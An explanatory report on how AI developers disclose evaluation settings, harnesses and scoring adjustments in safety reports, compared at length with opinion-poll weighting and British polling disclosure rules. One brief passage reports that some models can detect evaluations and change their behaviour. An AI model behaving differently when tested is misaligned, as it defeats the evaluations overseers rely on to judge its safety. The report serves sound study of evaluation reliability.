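# Disclosure of evaluation methods and adjustments in AI developers' safety reports

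## Published test results, adjustments and duties to disclose them

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a report on the safety tests they ran on each model and the results. They may call it a system card, model card or model report, and "safety report" covers all of these. Such reports go back to a 2019 proposal for "model cards", short documents in which developers would describe a model's intended use, how they had evaluated it and how well it performed (Samadi, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*).

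An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Adjustments are steps that change the figure between the raw record of a test and publication, and most readers never see them. Opinion polls raise the same problem because pollsters weight their interviews before publishing, so British pollsters have a duty to state their weighting targets and changes of method. The STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests is an attempt at something comparable for AI.

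It is an open question whether such duties make published results more reliable. The analogy with polling has a major weakness, because anyone can check a final poll against the election result, but most AI safety tests have no comparable outcome.

### Who publishes safety reports, and what rests on them

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists 28 model cards from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long. Model cards follow no common structure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. The cards also change after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda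 and updates alongside the original cards.

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to ship with it and what to work on in the next round of safety training. The company says that calling a new model safer than the last one means only that the new one scored better on a particular set of tests.

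Developers can also use results to place a model in a formal risk category. According to a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. The company also strengthened its safeguards and internal security. Developers usually test the models they want to release, and Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) that much of the testing is still done internally.

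### From a test log to a percentage

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a simulated company network. It must choose whether to test the finished product or a copy from some weeks earlier without the safeguards that customers will get. It also picks a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. It decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to draw out the model's best performance. It then sets 40 tasks and gives the model five attempts at each, producing a log of 200 runs.

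The model got in on 60 of 200 runs and failed on 120. The test server crashed on the other 20. On a closer look, 12 of the 60 successes came from a password that the task designers had left in a file by mistake. Here are four ways to calculate a headline figure from these results.

| Rule | Calculation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run, with crashes as failures | 60 of 200 | 30% |
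| Leave out the crashed runs | 60 of 180 | 33% |
| Leave out the crashed runs and give no credit for the stray password | 48 of 180 | 27% |
| Count a task as solved if any of its five attempts succeeded | 22 of 40 | 55% |

Suppose the developer requires extra safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 50%. The model scores below that threshold under three of the rules, but above it when solved tasks are counted. A developer could honestly use any of the four rules, and counting solved tasks is arguably the best for this purpose, since a real intruder can try again and needs to succeed only once. But with only 40 tasks, the result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around 22 of 40, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar tasks, runs from about 40% to 69%, which includes the threshold. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's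 innovation department (ISED), recommends publishing such intervals with almost every evaluation.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. In the standard harness, the scores of the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other.

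The evidence is probably too weak to support a general rule about how much the harness affects test results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses produce the same ranking of models and reported 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure was very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reported that changing a single harness setting moved one model's score by 0.267, a difference of only four tasks out of fifteen.

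Published results also depend on how outputs are scored and which runs are excluded. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored the same set of model outputs on MLE-Bench, a machine-learning test, changing only the definition of a pass. The pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3%. They also inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. The most common practice was to drop failures without showing how many there were.

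Most of these tests measure skill, but safety tests are no more robust. Anthropic warned that safety test results can change with the order of the answer options or with whether the questions are multiple-choice, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026).

### From interviews to a poll's headline figure

Another invented poll interviews 1,000 people in a country where 40% of adults have a degree. Graduates are easier to reach, so the sample has 600 of them. Party A has the support of 50% of the graduates and 35% of the rest, or 44% overall. The pollster weights the sample to match the population, so each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. This lowers Party A's reported support to 41%. If one in ten respondents in each group is undecided and the pollster leaves them out, the figure rises to 46%.

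The figure was 44 in the raw interviews, 41 at an intermediate stage, and 46 when published. Another firm that weighted by age and past vote instead, or that guessed how undecided people would vote, would publish a different figure from the same interviews.

Pollsters can check their final polls against election results, but AI developers mostly have no equivalent check for their test results. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires member firms to attach a statement of error to each poll of voting intentions for an election. The statement gives a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate, and a 2 in 3 chance that it lies within 2. These odds are based on how polls performed at recent general elections. Strictly speaking, a poll taken two years before a vote has no true value to be checked against either, but the firm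 behind it has a track record from its final polls.

No one can say how large the error is in a test of whether a model would help an amateur build a biological weapon. That would require past test scores, each paired with the amount of help that real amateurs went on to get. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judges that existing tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests provide so little information either way. Epoch AI's analysts still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter precautions. That may well be right as policy, but the company made an expensive decision using test results with an unknown margin of error.

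Some models can also now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Poll respondents mislead pollsters too, but polling differs in that an election exposes the bias and the pollster can correct for it next time.

Incidents after release and controlled trials with human volunteers can provide a partial check on some test results, but they come late and cover few of the tests in a typical safety report.

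### What exact disclosure consists of

The statement "We weighted the data to be representative of all adults" would fit almost any poll. For exact disclosure, a pollster lists the variables used in the adjustment, the weighting targets and their sources, and any changes in method.

The adjustment variables are the characteristics the publisher adjusted for. In the invented poll, these are education and the treatment of the undecided. In the invented test, they are the number of attempts, the crashed runs and the stray password. Model version, harness and elicitation are also adjustment variables, although they affect the results before the log exists.

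A poll's target is the population figure to which the pollster weights, here 40% graduates, and it might come from a census. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is the reference value or pass mark, which might come from a panel of human experts or the developer's own judgement. Developers often omit this information. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi complained that Anthropic's scores on biological tests had gone up again and that readers could not tell what higher score would have triggered the next threshold.

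A method change is a difference between how a publisher produced a figure and how it produced the previous one in the same series. AI developers already disclose some of these changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document to its system cards, has a section on thresholds that the company has changed since the previous edition. OpenAI noted in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations.

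These disclosures do not require a developer to publish its test questions. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, working methods for defeating safeguards, and test sets that later models might absorb in training. A developer can follow this advice and still state how many attempts it allowed or where it set the pass mark. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose safely, because a full account of the prompts that got a model to misbehave may also show others how to do it.

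### Three things that "reliable" can mean

A published result can be reliable in three senses. It can be accurate, meaning close to the true value. It can be comparable over time, so that a rise from one figure to the next reflects a change in the world. It can also be reliable in the sense that someone is likely to find any error it contains. A result can easily be reliable in one sense but not another. For example, if a pollster makes the same mistake every month, the figures are inaccurate but can still show the trend correctly.

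Comparability matters a lot in AI safety reports because so many of their claims are comparative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Supporting this claim requires giving both models the same test, even if the test doesn't measure either model's true level of safety.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored AI companies on their openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. They had also rewritten the indicators and added companies that earlier editions had not covered. They disclose both changes, but readers cannot tell from the averages alone how much of the fall comes from these changes and how much from changes in the companies' openness. Disclosing a change of method warns readers against a misleading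 comparison, but making the results comparable requires running the old and new methods side by side.

### Four ways disclosure might improve results

Disclosure could help most directly by letting outsiders find errors. Anthropic has corrected wrong evaluation numbers in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's figures on a health test after discovering that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Such corrections support this idea only where an outsider found the mistake using something the developer had disclosed. If auditors with inside access kept finding mistakes in fully disclosed results that no outside reader had caught, that would count against it.

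The best example of what outsiders can do comes from Masters and colleagues, who re-examined the public records of a tool-safety test called GAP and found that in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe, the model had made a forbidden tool call anyway. But they had the records of the runs, the equivalent of a poll's microdata (the anonymised individual answers). A statement of variables, targets and changes would not have been enough, and outsiders often lack even that. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and a third party had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the third parties about a sixth. Some of the data were collected automatically,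 so some settings may exist in documents that the software never reached. Some headline results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also depend on internal methods and configurations that outsiders cannot use, as Simula notes in *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Disclosure might also reduce errors before anyone reads what is disclosed, because publishers who expect scrutiny take more care. Testing this would require error rates from before and after a duty came in, compared with those of publishers without the duty. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would give much weaker evidence, since careful firms may be the first to volunteer. If error rates did not change, or if companies met the duty by publishing fewer results, that would count against the idea. Wan and colleagues show that companies respond to being ranked, though their evidence covers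 how much companies disclose and not how carefully they test. For the 2024 edition of the index, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. In 2025 the five big developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these firms want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

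Disclosure could also matter because readers might discount weak work. This would be fairly easy to test by giving policymakers or journalists the same score with and without an account of how the developer produced it, and seeing whether their confidence changes. If they quote the headline number either way, disclosure has no effect by this route. Some specialists do discount weak work. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that developers usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Policymakers are less likely to examine results that closely. All the policymakers Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical detail.

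Finally, if many groups disclose how they tested, researchers can pool the results and look for settings that mislead, which might show the field which methods work. This requires several groups to have tested the same thing, but Reuel and colleagues found that a single party had supplied all the results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Among the 181 groups of results that allowed a comparison between organisations, 94 differed by more than the study's 5% threshold, which makes no allowance for chance. When pollsters disagree, they can check after the election whose weighting came closest. To learn from their own disagreements, AI evaluators would need some other outside check, such as a trial with human volunteers or a record of incidents after release. The idea would gain support if methods chosen using pooled results predicted that check better than the methods they replaced. If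 years of disclosure brought no such gain, or no check ever became available, pooling results would do little to improve accuracy, although it could still help evaluators agree on a common procedure and so make their scores comparable.

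## One Florida poll weighted in five ways

In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four outside teams the raw data from one Florida poll and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. Including the Times's own estimate, the five results from the same 867 interviews ranged from Clinton ahead by 4 points to Trump ahead by 1. The arithmetic of weighting helps explain how competent analysts could differ so much.

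### How weighting works

In the earlier invented poll, graduates made up 60% of the sample but only 40% of adults. Real samples often have this fault too, as Pew Research Center explains, and pollsters correct it by giving every respondent a weight:

weight = target share ÷ sample share

With 40 ÷ 60 for graduates and 60 ÷ 40 for everyone else, Party A went from 44% to 41%.

Suppose the sample is also too old. Half of all adults are under 50, but only 340 of the 1,000 respondents are. The pollster now has four groups to balance.

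| Group | Interviews | Support for Party A | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 50 | 240 | 65% | 1.00 |
| Graduates aged 50 and over | 360 | 40% | 0.44 |
| Non-graduates under 50 | 100 | 50% | 2.59 |
| Non-graduates aged 50 and over | 300 | 30% | 1.14 |

The final weights come from raking, which adjusts the sample to each target in turn and repeats the cycle until it fits them all. After the education step, people under 50 make up 31% of the weighted sample. The pollster multiplies their weights by 50/31 and everyone else's by 50/69, which brings the under-50s to 50% but raises the share of graduates to 43%. Correcting education again leaves the under-50s at 49.5%. After a few more rounds, both variables match their targets and Party A's support is 45%, because the age correction moves support further than the education correction does, and in the opposite direction.

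White (2024), in *Raking to Improve Survey Weights*, notes that raking makes a survey more representative only if the population totals are accurate. Raking also matches each variable separately and ignores their combinations. Graduates under 50 end up as 24% of the invented sample, whether or not they are 24% of adults. A real poll can have the right shares of white voters and non-graduates but still have too few white voters without a degree.

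The pollster must also estimate who will vote. If it assumes that 50% of people under 50 and 80% of older people will turn out, and multiplies the weights by those probabilities, Party A's share falls to 42%. The same interviews have now produced estimates of 44%, 41%, 45% and 42%, and a pollster could defend any of the last three.

Weighting also widens the margin of error, because the estimate depends more heavily on a few people. Before the turnout step, the 100 younger non-graduates count as 259. If the sample happens to include five too many Party A supporters among them, the published figure rises by 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 without weights. A standard way to approximate the size of an equally precise unweighted poll is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² ÷ 1,370, or about 730 people, so the margin of error grows from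 3.1 points to 3.6. Some real polls use far more uneven weights. According to Scientific American, a 2016 poll for the Los Angeles Times gave one man up to 300 times the weight of its least-weighted respondent.

Even the wider margin accounts only for chance in who ended up in the sample, not for the pollster's choice of variables, targets or turnout rule.

### Five estimates from 867 interviews

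The Siena College Research Institute ran the Florida poll for the Times from 10 to 14 September, telephoning people on a list of registered voters. It estimated each respondent's probability of voting from their stated intention and their voting record. Siena Research Institute's *New York Times Upshot/Siena College Florida Poll* (2016) lists the other weighting variables as party registration, age, region, gender and race. The headline result was Clinton 41% and Trump 40%, with two minor candidates behind them. Clinton and Trump tied at 43% when interviewers offered the same people only those two candidates.

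Gelman, in *Trump +1 in Florida*, lists what the five sets of analysts made of the interviews.

| Analysts | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Charles Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Patrick Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| New York Times and Siena College | Clinton +1 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, David Rothschild and Andrew Gelman | Trump +1 |

Every team had the same respondents and answers, so sampling error and question wording cannot explain the spread in results. The differences arose in the analysis, as they did when Masters and colleagues rescored one set of AI outputs with a new definition of a pass. According to HuffPost, each outside team made its own likely-voter calculation. Cohn also attributed the differences partly to decisions about how to match respondents to the electorate.

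Gelman, a statistician, explained only his own team's choices, but their result was the outlier. The team used multilevel regression and poststratification. In this method, the analyst models support in many small groups, using data from similar groups to improve the estimates for groups with few respondents, and then combines the estimates according to each group's expected share of the electorate. The team estimated those shares by adjusting the makeup of Florida's 2012 voters for changes expected by 2016. The sample had too many registered Democrats compared with this expected electorate.

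Gelman called party registration the main reason his team's result differed from everyone else's. But Siena had also listed party registration among its variables. If both accounts are right, the use of that variable alone cannot explain why one analysis put Clinton ahead and the other Trump. The most likely explanation is that the two used different targets, but Siena did not publish its targets in its release.

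Moving one percentage point of the sample from Democrats to Republicans would cover most of the gap between Siena's estimate and that of Gelman's team. In the detailed tables of Siena Research Institute's *New York Times Upshot* (2016), the sample is 35% Democratic, 33% Republican and 32% independent or other. Clinton led by 77 points among the Democrats, while Trump led by 78 among the Republicans and by 2 among the rest. Those rounded figures imply a Clinton lead of about 0.6 points overall. With 34% Democrats and 34% Republicans, Trump would lead by 1.0.

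Weighting by education would have mattered much less in this poll. Siena did not list education as a weighting variable, and 46% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree. In its review of the 2016 polls, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) said it was critical to adjust for having too many graduates and found that many polls had not done so. But in the Florida sample, Clinton led by 5 points among graduates and trailed by 1 among everyone else. Cutting the share of graduates by ten percentage points would have reduced her lead by only about 0.6 points, ignoring any effect on the other variables.

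The choice of variables and targets probably accounts for more of the gap than the use of a more elaborate statistical technique. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Pew Research Center compared adjustment methods on online surveys and concluded that choosing the right variables mattered more than the method. Those surveys drew on volunteers rather than a voter list, so they are only loosely comparable to the Florida poll.

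Gelman thought the five results were closer than they looked, because a range of 5 points among five estimates corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points on the lead and only about 1 point on either candidate's share. That is fair, but this variation comes on top of sampling error. With 867 interviews, sampling error alone gives the lead a margin of about 6 points either way. Treating the spread among the analysts as a further, independent source of error raises the margin to about 7 points. This estimate is rough, since five analysts are too few to show how widely all reasonable pollsters would differ.

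Siena published a margin of error of 3.3 points for the poll. The textbook formula for 867 unweighted interviews gives the same number, so the margin seems not to account for weighting or the choice of weights. Cohn concluded that the usual margin understates the total error so badly that it was not worth reporting. HuffPost objected that readers given no figure might assume an error of half a point or eight points.

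Cohn published the demographic make-up of each team's adjusted electorate. Gelman welcomed this because it let readers judge each estimate by its assumed electorate as well as its headline result. His own team's weighting target was still hard to trace. He wrote in the comments under his post that he wasn't sure how the team had got its table of party registration by demographic group.

### One survey from October 2024

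Eight years later, Josh Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, did a similar exercise alone in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (2024). He used a national online survey from 7 to 14 October 2024, dropped undecided respondents and anyone with missing demographic data, and weighted the remaining 1,718 registered voters in various ways that a pollster might choose. The turnout weight in the last column counts people more if they said they were more likely to vote.

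| Weighted to match | Harris lead over Trump | With turnout weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw data) | 6.0 | |
| Demographics of 2016 voters | 7.3 | |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 | |
| Demographics of 2022 voters | 8.8 | |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party figures | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party figures | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, with 5% new voters | 5.2 | 5.1 |
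| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, with 15% new voters | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Kamala Harris's lead over Trump ranges from 0.9 to 9.0 points depending on the weighting. The turnout weight moves no result by more than 0.4 points, but the party target has a much larger effect. Even after demographic weighting, 40% of the sample were Democrats and 31% Republicans. Pew Research Center put the country at 33% Democratic and 32% Republican, while Gallup put it at 28% and 31%. Both are respectable sources for party identification, and switching between them moves the lead by 3 points.

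Weighting by past vote requires the pollster to guess how many people who did not vote in 2020 will vote this time. A quarter of the sample said they had not voted then, and they favoured Harris by 58 to 42, so her lead grows if the pollster expects more of them to vote.

Polls in general may have been less sensitive to weighting than the eight-point range from this one survey suggests. Brian Schaffner and Caroline Soler, in Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024. Does it matter?* (2024), compared national polls that weighted by a given variable with polls that did not, allowing for differences in interview method, date and the population covered. Weighting by education lowered Harris's lead by almost 2 points, and weighting by whether people lived in a city, suburb or rural area lowered it by just over 1. Weighting by party affiliation or by past vote changed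 it by 0.2 points or less.

Those last figures seem to conflict with the table above, where adding party to the demographics cuts the lead by 5 to 8 points, because the two analyses measure different things. Josh Clinton corrected one sample with an unusually large share of Democrats. Correcting a sample with too many Republicans would have moved the lead the other way. Schaffner and Soler measured an average across firms, where such corrections can partly cancel. Firms with balanced samples may also have seen less need to weight by party. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much weighting by party changed any one poll.

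The variables pollsters weight by have changed a good deal since the Florida experiment. Schaffner and Soler found that just over half of national polls in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign weighted by education, compared with 83% in 2024. The share using either party affiliation or past vote rose from a quarter to about three-quarters. An AAPOR task force examining the 2024 polls also surveyed firms directly, and *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 39 firms. Among those that weighted their data, 92% always included age and 92% always included education. Firms differed more on political variables. About 26% always weighted by party identification, 34% sometimes did and 39% never did. For past vote, the shares were 32%, 42% and 26%.

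The firms also used different turnout rules. Of the 29 that modelled likely voters, 14 sorted people into voters and non-voters, 11 gave each person a probability of voting, and most of the rest did both.

Pasek and colleagues also reweighted survey data that the firms had shared with them. In 48 samples that recorded how people had voted in 2020, the raw interviews overstated the Democratic lead by an average of 9.9 points. Weighting to common demographics reduced the error to 5.1 points, and the firms' own weights reduced it to 4.3. The weighted figures were therefore usually more accurate than the raw ones.

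Adding past vote to the weighting also makes polls agree more closely, which does not necessarily make them more accurate. The COVID States Project's *A few more thoughts on weighting* found that its estimates overshot FiveThirtyEight's poll averages by about 3 points. With past-vote weighting, the average gap was 1.4 points. Pasek and colleagues attribute the unusually close agreement among polls in 2024 to similar methods and found no sign that firms were copying each other. They warn that similar methods can also produce shared blind spots.

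### What "weighted to be representative" leaves out

Suppose a newspaper had published Josh Clinton's survey with Harris ahead by 0.9 points. The table shows how many of his weighted versions would fit each of three different notes on the method.

| What the pollster discloses | Versions that fit | Possible Harris lead |
|---|---|---|
| "Weighted to be representative of voters" | 11 | 0.9 to 9.0 |
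| The variables: sex, age, race, education, region and party, with no turnout weight | 2 | 0.9 or 3.9 |
| The variables and the targets: 2020 voters and Gallup's party figures | 1 | 0.9 |

From the first note, a reader could infer little more than that the pollster had adjusted the data in some way. The reader could not tell whether the pollster had weighted by education, which about half of national polls did in 2016. The second note rules out most of the alternatives but still leaves a 3-point gap, which was larger than the lead in many 2024 polls. Siena's release on the Florida poll was roughly as detailed as the second note.

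When a pollster names its weighting target, readers can dispute it. Schaffner and Soler point out that Gallup had Democrats 3 points ahead in party affiliation in August 2024 and Republicans 5 points ahead in September. A pollster using Gallup's figures would therefore need to give the month as well as the source. A reader who thought the September figure was a blip could then discount the poll, and could use published breakdowns like Siena's to estimate roughly how much a different target would change the result. Calculating the change properly would require the microdata. Josh Clinton published his data and code, and Siena invited requests for its data.

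A record of method changes would also prevent readers from mistaking a change in weighting for a change in opinion. If a pollster had weighted this survey by demographics alone one month and added Gallup's party figures the next, Harris's lead would have dropped from 9.0 points to 0.9 even if no voters had changed their minds. Newspapers would probably have reported the drop as a collapse in her support.

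Pasek and colleagues found that published poll results often leave out the weighting variables, the turnout model or how the pollster set its targets. They filled some of these gaps by sending the polling firms a questionnaire, which an ordinary reader can't do.

Exact disclosure can show why two figures differ, but not which is right. Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, according to *How did Donald Trump Surprisingly Win the 2016 United States Presidential Election?* (2018), so Gelman's team came closest to the result. That does not prove their adjustment was the correct one, because the interviews took place some eight weeks before the vote. AAPOR estimates that about 13% of voters in Florida and two other states made up their minds in the last week, and that in Florida these people favoured Trump by 17 points. These late deciders alone would add about 2.2 points to Trump's final margin, enough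 to turn a 1-point Clinton lead into the actual result. Siena's estimate may therefore have described Florida in September just as well.

In the 2024 exercise, all 11 of Josh Clinton's weighted versions put Harris too high. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points, and weighting by demographics alone gave a less accurate figure than the raw data. Pew Research Center cites earlier studies of online samples in which demographic weighting also sometimes increased bias. Clinton had warned before the vote that weighting works only if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't. If independents who support Trump avoid surveys, giving more weight to the independents who did reply makes the estimate worse, even when the pollster has published the target for independents and that target is exactly right.

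## British pollsters' duty to state weighting targets and changes of method

Final polls for the British general election of 7 May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34% each, on average, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. The polls were wrong because the people who answered them differed from similar people who didn't. Within a day, the Market Research Society and the British Polling Council, the association to which most British political pollsters belong, announced an independent inquiry chaired by Patrick Sturgis, a professor of research methods at the University of Southampton. The inquiry reported in March 2016, and the Council immediately tightened its disclosure rules.

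Three general elections have followed under the tighter rules, and the polls did badly at two of them.

### The final polls of 2015

Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, compared the result with the final polls of nine Council members. None of those polls had either party more than two points ahead. Only 19 of 91 polls in the last weeks of the campaign showed a gap of more than two points. During those weeks, politicians and journalists discussed which parties might form a coalition.

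The polls were accurate on the smaller parties, with an average error of 1 point for the Liberal Democrats and 1.4 points each for UKIP and the Greens. But every member's poll missed the gap between the two largest parties in the same direction. Errors due to chance would have fallen on both sides of the result, so something had to be wrong with the methods.

One published poll got the Conservative lead about right. SurveyMonkey, an American company outside the Council, had the Conservatives on 34% and Labour on 28%. But both figures were too low, and its average error across all the parties was larger than the other firms'.

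### How the inquiry found the cause

Sturgis and his colleagues first checked the firms' calculations. The nine firms gave them the microdata from their first, second-last and last polls of the campaign, along with their weighting targets. The panel recalculated the published estimates and matched them to within rounding. It also compared the firms' demographic targets with official population estimates and found them correct. This was worth checking because some pollsters had used inaccurate targets in 1992, when the polls failed in a similar way. Past vote and party identification have no definitive population figures, so the panel could confirm only that each firm had hit the target it had chosen.

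ICM had added half of its undecided respondents to the party they had voted for in 2010, and reported that this raised the Conservative lead by 2 points. The panel could not reproduce this one effect, because ICM had done the step by hand and could not say which respondents it had reallocated.

The panel then looked for a late swing to the Conservatives. Six firms had re-contacted their respondents after the election, and five of these surveys were usable. If many people had changed their minds late, more respondents should have reported voting Conservative than had said they would before the election. The Conservative lead grew by an average of 1.8 points between the two interviews, or 0.6 points when the panel gave larger surveys more weight. This shift disappeared when the panel counted only people from the final polls. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that late swing explained at most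 about one point of the error.

The re-contact surveys also made it hard to blame the polling error on "shy Tories", people who vote Conservative but won't admit it to a pollster. Such people would have had to lie both before the election and just after it. Yet two academic surveys soon afterwards found, if anything, a slightly higher share of Conservative voters than the actual result. People seem unlikely to have hidden a Conservative vote on an online form in May and then over-reported it to an interviewer a few weeks later.

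Errors in predicting turnout were a more plausible cause, but the polls would have been about as wrong even if the pollsters had known which of their respondents would vote. Most firms asked people how likely they were to vote and converted the answers into weights by rules of thumb. These weights predicted turnout poorly. But when the panel recalculated the polls using only respondents who later said they had voted, the results still ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 points to a Conservative lead of 0.5, compared with a Labour lead of 2.7 to a Conservative lead of 0.7 in the final polls.

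Other explanations were ruled out more quickly. Overseas voters were only 0.2% of the electorate. Postal voters made up 21% of the samples that recorded postal voting and 20.9% of the actual vote. The British Election Study, an academic survey, moved the voting question to different places in its online questionnaire and found no effect on Conservative support.

The panel had ruled out the other explanations, which left the samples themselves, and it also had direct evidence that they were at fault. The British Election Study's face-to-face survey and the British Social Attitudes survey both choose addresses at random, call repeatedly until someone answers and don't allow substitutes. They gave the Conservatives leads of 7 and 6 points. Both took place after the election, and knowing who had won might have led more people to say they had voted Conservative. But the pollsters' re-contact surveys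 also took place after the election, and they were hardly more accurate than the final polls. The main remaining difference was how the two kinds of survey had found their respondents.

The panel also used the academic surveys to imitate an ordinary poll. It kept only the people interviewers reached at the first call and weighted them by the usual demographics. In the British Social Attitudes survey, this turned a 6-point Conservative lead into an 8-point Labour lead. The British Election Study moved less, to a Conservative lead of 1 to 3 points. People who were easy to reach were more likely to support Labour than demographically similar people who were hard to reach.

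The panel found no single missing variable that would have corrected the samples. In three online polls, the group aged 65 and over had too few people over 75 and apparently nobody over 90. But the Conservative lead was 21 points among the over-75s and 22 among the younger pensioners, so correcting the imbalance would have changed almost nothing. The polls also had too many people who said they had voted in 2010, especially among the young. Sturgis and his colleagues thought the causes were probably too interconnected for any one new weight to fix.

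### What the microdata added

Even an exact list of every weighting variable, target and source, published before the 2015 election, would not have exposed the polling error, because the demographic targets were right and the firms had applied them properly. The error came from who had answered within each weighted group. Finding it took individual records, a set of better surveys for comparison and the election result.

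The microdata also let the panel investigate whether the pollsters had "herded", meaning that their choices had made their results more alike than chance should allow. Five of the nine firms had changed their adjustments during the campaign, so the panel reran the final polls using each firm's methods from its first poll of the campaign. The newer methods had moved the lead slightly in the right direction and brought the polls slightly closer together. But reverting to the old methods raised the panel's measure of disagreement between the polls by less than 10%, and it would have had to double to match the level early in the campaign. The changes were therefore not the main reason the polls converged.

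When the panel weighted all the final polls the same way, by sex, age, region and 2010 vote, the results ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead. The firms' own adjustments had brought their published results closer together. This may have been innocent, since a firm might choose adjustments that suit its own way of sampling. Sturgis and his colleagues thought collusion unlikely, but they could not tell what had caused the convergence.

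They also had no record of polls that firms had conducted but not published. One known example is a Survation telephone poll, carried out on 6 May but not published until 8 May, which put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, almost exactly the result. The panel put the poll's accuracy down to chance or to the very short interviewing period of six hours. Even so, a reader who knew about it on election day would have been less sure of a tie.

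### The recommendations and the present rules

Four of the inquiry's twelve recommendations, numbers 7 to 10, concern exact disclosure, access to data and registration. The British Polling Council adopted three of the four with immediate effect in its response of March 2016, the *BPC Inquiry Report*. The table compares them with the council's published overview of the rules for its members.

| Recommendation | Response in 2016 | Overview of the present rules |
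|---|---|---|
| 7. State the weighting variables, the population totals and the source of those totals | Adopted at once as "greater transparency" about weighting | Members describe their weighting and give weighted and unweighted figures for every variable used. The overview does not mention sources |
| 8. State any change to the adjustments since the last published poll | Adopted at once | Members specify any change since their last poll of the same voting intentions, including changes to sampling, weighting and the treatment of undecided people |
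| 9. Release microdata at the Council's request to its disclosure sub-committee and any outside agents it appoints | Adopted at once, for any inquiry or committee that the Council sets up | No specific duty in the overview, which expects members to answer "reasonable requests for data" |
| 10. Register each poll before interviewing starts, with its method, planned sample size, targets and dates | Left for later consideration | No such duty |

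On recommendation 7, the missing clause about sources matters more for some targets than for others. Readers can usually work out a target from the weighted figures, because weighting makes the sample match it. If a poll's weighted sample is 51% women, the target was about 51%, which anyone can check against the census. But a target for interest in politics or party identification might come from one of several surveys or from the firm's own past polls, and the weighted figure alone doesn't show which.

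The recommendation dealt only with statistical adjustments, but the rule on method changes also requires a firm to declare other changes, such as a move from telephone to online interviews. However, the rule covers only voting intentions, so a firm has no specific duty to flag a change in how it weights its polls on immigration or the health service.

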